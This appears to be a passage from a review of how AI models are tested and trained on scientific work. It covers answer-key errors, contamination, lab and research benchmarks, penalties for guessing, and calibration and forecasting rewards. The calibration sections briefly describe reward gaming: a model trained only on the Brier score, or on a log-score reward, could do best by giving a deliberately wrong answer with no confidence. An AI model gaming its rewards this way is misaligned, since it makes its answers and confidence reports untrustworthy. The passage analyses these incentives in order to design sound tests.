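FutureHouse published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted. HLE's developers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in independent testing, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). Having fewer errors in the answer key makes this score easier to interpret, but it can't be compared directly with the 74.2% because that came from a different model and set of questions.

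### Contamination

A high score can also come from memory if test questions or their answers got into the model's training text, for example because someone discussed them on a forum. This is called contamination. A model with web access can also find a published answer during the test.

OpenAI keeps part of FrontierScience private to detect contamination. Suppose a model scores 70% on the published questions and 50% on private ones of equal difficulty. Without contamination, it would presumably have solved half of the published questions too. To reach 70%, it must have memorized the answers to about 40% of the published questions, assuming it memorizes easy and hard ones equally often.

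However, the two parts of FrontierScience may not be equally difficult, because experts picked the published problems instead of drawing them at random. Models from before publication provide a better baseline, since they can't have seen either part. If an older model scores 5 points higher on the published part than on the other, and a newer model scores 20 points higher, contamination could explain the extra 15 points.

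Other tests use unpublished results. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, uses 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. No training text could contain the answers, but 21 results is a very small sample.

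Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking its answer keys. FutureHouse could find the doubtful keys in HLE only because the questions were public.

### Research problems in physics

Answer keys can also be wrong when physicists write questions for their own field. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 problems in condensed matter theory, which studies how large numbers of interacting particles produce effects such as superconductivity. An international panel of researchers wrote problems that they would expect a strong graduate student or research assistant to solve. They tried the problems on four models from Google and OpenAI and revised them to make them harder. Another panel member checked a problem's answer only after all four models had failed to solve it.

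A program compares the model's final answer with the writer's and gives no partial credit, because Pan and colleagues hold that a research result has to be entirely right before others can build on it. Some answers contain quantum operators, for which AB and BA can be different, so the program rearranges these expressions into a standard order before comparing them.

GPT-5 solved 30% of the problems, and the average for 17 models was 11.4%. Some wrong answers violated basic symmetries that a physicist would use to check a result. No model solved 18 of the problems, and only one model solved each of another eight. In a test selected this way, errors in the answer key are most likely to be among the problems that no model solves.

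At least one key printed in the paper appears to be wrong. The problem concerns an open chain of N quantum spins, with links that alternate between two types, and asks how many states share the lowest energy. The printed answer is 2^(N/2 − 1), which is 1 for a chain of two spins. But that chain has a single link, with energy

$$H=-\sigma_1^x\sigma_2^x,$$

and its energy is lowest both when the two spins point along +x and when they point along −x. The correct number is therefore 2. The printed formula may be meant for a closed ring, or it may be a misprint. A model that answered correctly would lose the point, which on a test of 50 problems is 2% of the total score.

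The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better. The test covers only problems with a single answer that a program can check.

### Judgment in the life sciences

Liu, Ho and colleagues argue in *LifeSciBench* that most biology tests ask narrow questions about knowledge, while real work is often ambiguous. Their test contains 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with doctoral-level training and experience in biotechnology or pharmaceutical companies. A model might have to interpret conflicting results, design an experiment or decide whether laboratory evidence justifies a clinical trial.

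OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes a test that grades answers against rubrics, with an average of 25 criteria per task. An answer passes if it earns 70% of the points. The correct response had to be verifiable or agreed on by at least 90% of the reviewers in the field, so the test leaves out questions that divide specialists.

| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 25.7% | 36.1% |
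| Text only | 29.9% | 45.1% |
| With files or web links | 21.9% | 28.1% |

Models had particular trouble extracting information from complex figures and long sequence files. GPT-Rosalind also passed only 14.8% of the tasks that required a number. Exact answers leave less room for partial success, so some of these failures may be small errors. But even one wrong letter in a DNA sequence ordered for gene editing can ruin an experiment.

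On 109 of the tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points but passed in fewer than 20% of attempts. OpenAI reports that in such cases a model may find the relevant evidence but miss a constraint or make an incomplete calculation. These answers could help scientists, but could also mislead them if left unchecked.

Of a separate group of 453 reviewers, 96.5% agreed that the tasks were scientifically grounded and answerable. This is good evidence that the tasks are realistic, but weaker evidence that the rubrics are right, because a reviewer can approve of a task without solving it. Having some reviewers work through the tasks without seeing the rubrics would be a stricter check.

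Each task is also self-contained. The model never has to gather new evidence or change its plan after an experiment fails, so a pass shows only that it can handle one stage of a project.

### Working from raw data

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, with 100 tasks based on raw data from routine biology experiments. OpenAI made the test with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The model has to interpret images of gels and bacterial colonies as well as instrument readings, spot errors, and decide whether the data support a conclusion. The reference answers, such as the number of colonies on a plate, come from the same experiments.

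GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test. In one task, Astra distinguished two band patterns on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, which made its total about 12% too high.

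Because of the second error, comparing a model's count with a reference number is an incomplete check. On a plate with 100 colonies, a model that missed 10 and counted 22 empty spots would report 112. If it missed 20 and counted 20 empty spots, it would report 100, the correct count. Markers on the image would reveal both errors.

The tasks in BioBasicsBench are short and use experiments that someone else has already run. Most tests of data analysis also have short tasks, which take a person about an hour, as Koch (2026) notes in *BixBench3*. Koch's employer, Edison Scientific, designed BixBench3 to be on the scale of a whole study. It has 20 tasks, each based on a published paper in computational biology. The agent receives the raw data, the aim of the study and a general plan, and has to build the analysis itself. A program compares the agent's outputs, such as a table of genes that are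 more active in one group of cells than in another, with 138 outputs from the original papers.

Edison Scientific tested 13 models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 0.48, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest, 0.00. An average attempt took 6.8 hours, processed 102 million tokens and cost $43, and the most expensive attempt cost $525. At the average price, one attempt by every model at every task would cost about $11,000, so it is expensive to repeat the test often enough to measure chance variation.

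The published study is a strong reference for whether an agent can reproduce an analysis, but a weaker one for whether the analysis is correct. Scientists often have several reasonable ways to clean data or set a threshold, and an agent could lose points for choosing differently from the paper. It could also lose points for correcting a mistake in the paper. The general plan removes some of this ambiguity, but it also means the agent doesn't have to decide what to study or how to approach it.

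### Choosing the next experiment

Laboratory records contain thousands of decisions about what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) turned 20 of them, from drug discovery and genomics, into tasks. The agent receives the records that existed at the time and has to commit to a next step. The reference answer is the laboratory's own decision, broken down into 20 to 22 criteria.

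GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, but Astra took 5 minutes on a typical task and Opus took 35 minutes. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often helped, so Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it.

However, the laboratory may not have chosen the best experiment. Its choice may have depended on which chemicals were in stock or on a colleague's preference, and nobody knows what the alternatives would have shown. An agent that suggested a better experiment could get a low score.

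A different approach is to ask other experts which choice they prefer. TASTE, a test that Anthropic describes on its alignment blog, has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with labels based on the preferences of experienced researchers. Other researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. A model that scored above 77% would match the labels more often than a typical researcher does, but this wouldn't show that its preferred proposals lead to better results.

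*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results to evaluate models on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or training a model to resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent runs them and reports the results. The coding agent is the same for every model, which separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. The model can use up to 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 AI chip.

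Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task is the reference. The comparison with a model uses the ratio

$$m=\frac{T_{\text{expert}}(s)}{T_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where s is the lower of the two final scores and T is the computation needed to reach it. The lower-scoring side counts as having used its full 40 hours. If the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, m is 40/20, or 2. If the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, m is 10/40, or 0.25.

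Claude Opus 5.5 had an average ratio of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computation as the best experts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were so few tasks. The comparison favours the experts in one respect, because it compares the best human attempt with the model's average over several attempts. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with an expert, most of it salary.

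The transcripts show where the experts were still better. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. It also tended to test several changes in one experiment, which makes it harder to tell which ones worked.

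To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had another Claude model search the literature for the methods in 540 of the models' final submissions. It judged no component to be invented, either in these submissions or in the experts'. This is weak evidence that models can't invent, because the tasks may reward skilled combination of known methods.

Every task also comes with a quick and reliable way to measure progress, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts, who had not tried the harder version, would probably have done worse on it too. TasteVal also doesn't test how well a model chooses research problems. Its results may not carry over to chemistry or biology, where an experiment can take weeks and the equipment can fail.

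### Simulated and real experiments

Test writers can simulate a chemical reaction, so they know its true mechanism. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) built 200 simulated reactions, each following one of 20 known mechanisms. The agent gets five experiments to identify the mechanism. It chooses the starting concentrations, receives noisy measurements and sees how well each mechanism fits them. If extra starting material should slow the reaction under one mechanism and speed it up under another, an experiment with a lot of starting material will distinguish the two.

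Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten agents, identified the mechanism more often than two standard methods for planning experiments. A program that could simulate every mechanism before choosing an experiment did better still. Weaker agents often recognised which mechanisms were plausible but had trouble predicting how the results would differ between them. Kuroki and colleagues based this diagnosis on scores from model judges. Two chemists also marked 60 of the reasoning traces, and their marks supported the diagnosis for predictions, but less consistently for the design of experiments.

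The hidden mechanism is a perfect reference for the simulation, where the true mechanism is always one of the 20 candidates, but a real reaction might have a mechanism outside that list.

Another test, AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), shows how much models' scores can differ between simulation and the laboratory. DeepTech reports that an international team connected seven models to automated laboratories and ran 4,079 real experiments. In the main tasks, a model usually had 12 attempts to find a mixture of liquids with a given colour. The measured colour determines success, so the test uses no expert answer key. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on these tasks in simulation and 16.46 in the laboratory. With eight ingredients, none of the 54 real runs met the strict target.

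Partway through some runs, the team secretly made the equipment dispense the wrong volumes. The models got back to the target in 12 of these 20 runs. Gemini, which had been the best at finding mixtures, failed in all three of its runs. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different colour and correctly concluded that something had changed, but it kept combining measurements from before and after the fault until the last round. Kimi found a similar inconsistency, attributed it to noise and never got back to the target.

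## Scoring confidence and learning from outcomes in the world

Someone who doesn't know a person's birthday can say so or guess a date. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, guessing is the better choice because it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining alone produces errors on such facts, and they argue in the same paper that this kind of scoring helps the errors persist through post-training. Developers compare models and methods largely by test scores, so a method that makes a model admit ignorance can appear to make the model worse.

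### How common tests score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench (a programming test) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, language models score replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

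*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of the table shows scores with one point deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
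| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its higher accuracy doesn't come from greater knowledge. When the researchers added to the prompt that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

### A stated confidence threshold

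The proposed remedy is to add an instruction to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability q of being correct, its expected score for answering is

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence q is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). At 60% confidence, answering averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so the model should answer. With t = 0, there is no penalty, and the model should always guess.

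Exams for people, such as India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers and explained the scoring in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues want established AI tests to explain the penalty in their prompts, because developers pay less attention to separate tests of false answers. When the penalty isn't stated, a model that often declines to answer scores best if the penalty is high, and one that guesses more scores best if it is low. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust how readily it answers, so the same model can score best whatever the penalty.

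The 2026 paper tested this idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce errors, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Gemini's falling from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the same technique raised all four scores, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

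The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the technique, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

### Adoption and objections

Few tests have adopted penalties so far. Kalai and colleagues point to the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which deducts one point per error, equivalent to t = 0.5. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points per error, equivalent to t = 0.8, in a test of systems that look up documents before they answer. The test's designers don't tell the systems about the penalty, because they want to measure how often the products abstain in normal use.

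Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain that calibration error can't replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

They also acknowledge objections to their proposal. People rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like everyday use. Sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude, because it treats a small slip and a dangerous mistake alike and has no place for a hedged answer such as "probably between 5 and 10 micrometres", which a scientist might find useful.

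Penalties also magnify the effect of faulty answer keys. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, but 5 of the keys are wrong. It scores 95 under ordinary scoring. With t = 0.9, it also loses 9 points for each of the 5 answers marked wrong, so its score drops to 95 − 45 = 50. Audits of some sets of expert-written questions have found doubtful keys for well over 5% of the questions, so high thresholds are only suitable for carefully checked tests.

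### The Brier score

An answer given under a confidence threshold of 0.75 could have a 76% or a 99% chance of being right, and a scientist deciding whether to repeat a measurement would want to know which. Researchers can instead ask the model for a probability and score that probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If c is the stated confidence, and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is (c − a)², and lower scores are better.

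Suppose the answer is correct with probability p. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The model's choice of c affects only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero when c = p. With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and stating 0.9 gives 0.33. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The simpler penalty |c − a| is not proper. With the same p, its expected value is 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1, so it rewards overconfidence.

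The second term, p(1 − p), makes the Brier score more informative than calibration alone. A perfectly calibrated model that states 60% for every answer has a Brier score of 0.24. Another perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy might state 90% for half of its answers and 30% for the rest. Its score is 0.15, the average of 0.09 and 0.21. The score is lower because the model's confidence helps to tell right answers from wrong ones.

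The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives ln c for a correct answer with confidence c and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so higher is better. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99.9% confidence scores −6.9, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

### Calibration as part of the reward

A model trained only to lower its Brier score could give an answer it knows to be wrong and state 0% confidence, for a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the score with the ordinary reward for a correct answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

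$$R=a-(c-a)^2$$

With honest confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true confidence. Adding the logarithmic score to the reward for correctness can instead favor a deliberately wrong answer. At p = 0.5, an answer with honest confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence gets about 0.

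Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the evidence. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
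|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. In a similar experiment on mathematics, RLCR and training for correctness both reached about 73% accuracy, but RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The reward mattered more than the prompt. Just asking the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

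On the six other tests, which included GPQA, the RLCR model's confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. In separate attempts at the same question, the model could also give incompatible answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%. A scientist should therefore check a model's calibration in their own field before relying on it.

The weight of the calibration term also matters. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards. The table gives the model's accuracy on a modified version of HotpotQA.

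| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, a model that accurately reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 0.5. Below this implicit threshold, it scores better by abstaining, that is, by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence, and Tan and colleagues saw models do this. The doubled score did almost no harm on an easier mathematics set, but on a harder one, accuracy fell to zero even on the easy questions. This may be because a model that starts abstaining early in training gets no more practice at solving the problems.

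Tan and colleagues also prove that well-designed confidence rewards and stated thresholds are closely related. Suppose a model with confidence c faces every threshold between 0 and 1 and answers only when the threshold is below c. If each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total score is

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{or}\quad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt=-c^2$$

for a correct or a wrong answer respectively. These are exactly the rewards in RLCR. Training with RLCR therefore amounts to training on Kalai and colleagues' scheme at all thresholds at once.

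### Training a model to obey a threshold

A model could also learn to follow whatever confidence threshold the user states. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model abstained equally often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight attempts abstain and six are wrong, GRPO gives the abstentions an advantage of +1.73 and the errors −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9.

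He and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide. In the same group, the abstentions now get +0.75 when an error costs 1 point and +6.75 when it costs 9. Such large values can make training unstable, so the researchers gradually scale down the rewards for high thresholds during training.

Averaged over eight tests, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A user who asked for 90% accuracy would still have got only 81%. The shortfall was worst on obscure facts, and on one set of these a larger, 30-billion-parameter model fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. He and colleagues had trained the models on mathematics and HotpotQA, so what the models learned about when to abstain didn't fully carry over to other questions.

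### Questions that time has answered

All these rewards still compare the model's answer with an answer key that someone wrote. A question about the future can instead be scored against what actually happens. For example, a model can predict whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month, and a month later anyone can look up whether it did.

Developers don't have to wait for outcomes if they use past events that the model hasn't read about. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, built a data set of such events from news articles. They used only articles from before a cutoff date to write yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and companies. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles and recorded the outcomes. The researchers discarded questions it couldn't answer with high confidence.

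They then trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with prediction dates from July 2024 to January 2025, all about events after the end of its pretraining data. Four times per question, the model read the earlier articles, reasoned and stated a probability. The reward was the logarithmic score. The test questions had prediction dates from February 2025 on; 500 came from the same procedure and 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions.

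| Model | Brier score, news questions | Calibration error, news questions | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, so the original model was hardly better than that. After training, it beat a model seven times its size. Part of the gain may come from learning how often such events happen. If a quarter of the questions had the answer "yes", always forecasting 25% would score 0.1875, and Turtel and colleagues don't include a base-rate forecast like this in their comparisons.

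A single outcome is a noisy guide to whether a probability was right. Suppose events of some type happen 70% of the time, and a model answers 70% in half of its attempts and 90% in the other half. Whenever the event happens, the overconfident attempts score higher. GRPO usually subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which would give the overconfident attempts an advantage of +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, so training would make the model more overconfident. Turtel and colleagues subtract only the mean. The overconfident attempts then get an advantage of +0.13 when the event happens and −0.55 when it doesn't, for an average of −0.08, so training pushes the model towards 70%.

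A control experiment in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) shows that training on real outcomes improves language models' forecasts more than exposure to the same material alone. The researchers had two 14-billion-parameter models write pairs of forecasts with reasons, ranked each pair by closeness to the real outcome, and trained the models on the rankings. Accuracy improved by 7 to 10% over both the original models and copies trained on the same material with randomised outcomes.

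*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to search the web and read pages for evidence before it forecasts, using more than 2,100 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. On 265 test questions, the model scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, a difference far too small to rank them. But the trained model has only 3 billion active parameters and cost about 5% as much to run.

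Web search makes it harder to keep later information out. A page from March may contain a correction from May, so Afifi and colleagues use several layers of filters. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) warns that news dates can also mislead, because newspapers report some events late, including scientific breakthroughs. A model could then appear to predict a result reported in June that its training text already described in April. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids much of this problem by training on a daily stream of questions that nobody can answer yet, but the rewards come only once the answers are known.

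Most of these questions concern public affairs, so the results are indirect evidence about science, though *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* reports that the improvement in calibration carried over to other kinds of questions. Some direct evidence comes from AI research, where training on the recorded results of competing ideas helped small models outperform much larger ones.

### Predicting experiments before anyone reports them

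*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests how well AI systems predict the results of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, much as Mendeleev used his periodic table to predict the density and atomic weight of gallium years before chemists isolated it. The results stay hidden until the system commits to a prediction. The systems tested include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which run as agents, so they can write code as well as reason from memory.

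Hiding the results is a stronger safeguard than using recently published papers, as BrainBench did, because a recent paper's findings may have appeared earlier in a draft or talk. But if laboratories mainly contribute experiments that worked, a system can still do well by always predicting success. A fair test would compare each system with a forecaster who knows only how often such experiments succeed.

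Scoring probabilities would be particularly useful for predictions of experiments, because Sehwag and colleagues found that models' stated confidence in these predictions had almost no relation to whether they were right. A Brier score penalises this mismatch, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

### Measurements as feedback

A laboratory can also return its measurements to the model that proposed the experiment. The simplest way is to add each result to the prompt, so that the model can choose the next experiment without any change to its weights. The models that mixed coloured liquids in automated laboratories worked like this. Developers can instead use the measurements as rewards in training, which may help the model do better on later problems too.

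In both cases, the outcome decides which answer is right, not an expert's opinion. A model that attributed ulcers to bacteria would have scored well against a trial of antibiotics, even when most doctors still disagreed. But somebody has to run the trial first, and people usually choose experiments based on what they already think is plausible.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describe laboratory feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy, and note that each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can check many candidates at almost no cost. A laboratory that made and measured 96 new molecules every day would need more than 37 years to match the 1.3 million checks in the last stage of ether0's training.

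Cost also limits how many times a laboratory can repeat an experiment. Suppose a new catalyst raises a reaction's yield by 5 percentage points, but the yield varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the laboratory tests the old and new catalysts once each, the old one will come out ahead about a third of the time. With 16 runs of each, that happens only about 4% of the time, but the comparison costs 16 times as much. A model rewarded on the results of single runs will often learn from random variation.

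Some measurement errors don't average out. Many drug-screening tests detect activity by a glow, so a compound that glows by itself can look active every time. A model trained on those readings would learn to propose glowing compounds, just as models trained on text learn a false rule when the text applies it consistently. Repeating the test wouldn't expose the mistake, but a test that doesn't rely on light would.

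A correct prediction can fit several explanations. Suppose a compound slows an enzyme, either because it blocks the enzyme or because it makes the solution too acidic. If the chance of the observed slowdown is 90% under blocking and 80% under acidity, seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of blocking by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A model that proposed the wrong explanation would probably get the same reward for predicting the slowdown as a model that proposed the right one. If the laboratory repeats the experiment at constant acidity, and the chances become 90% and 10%, a slowdown multiplies the odds by 9.
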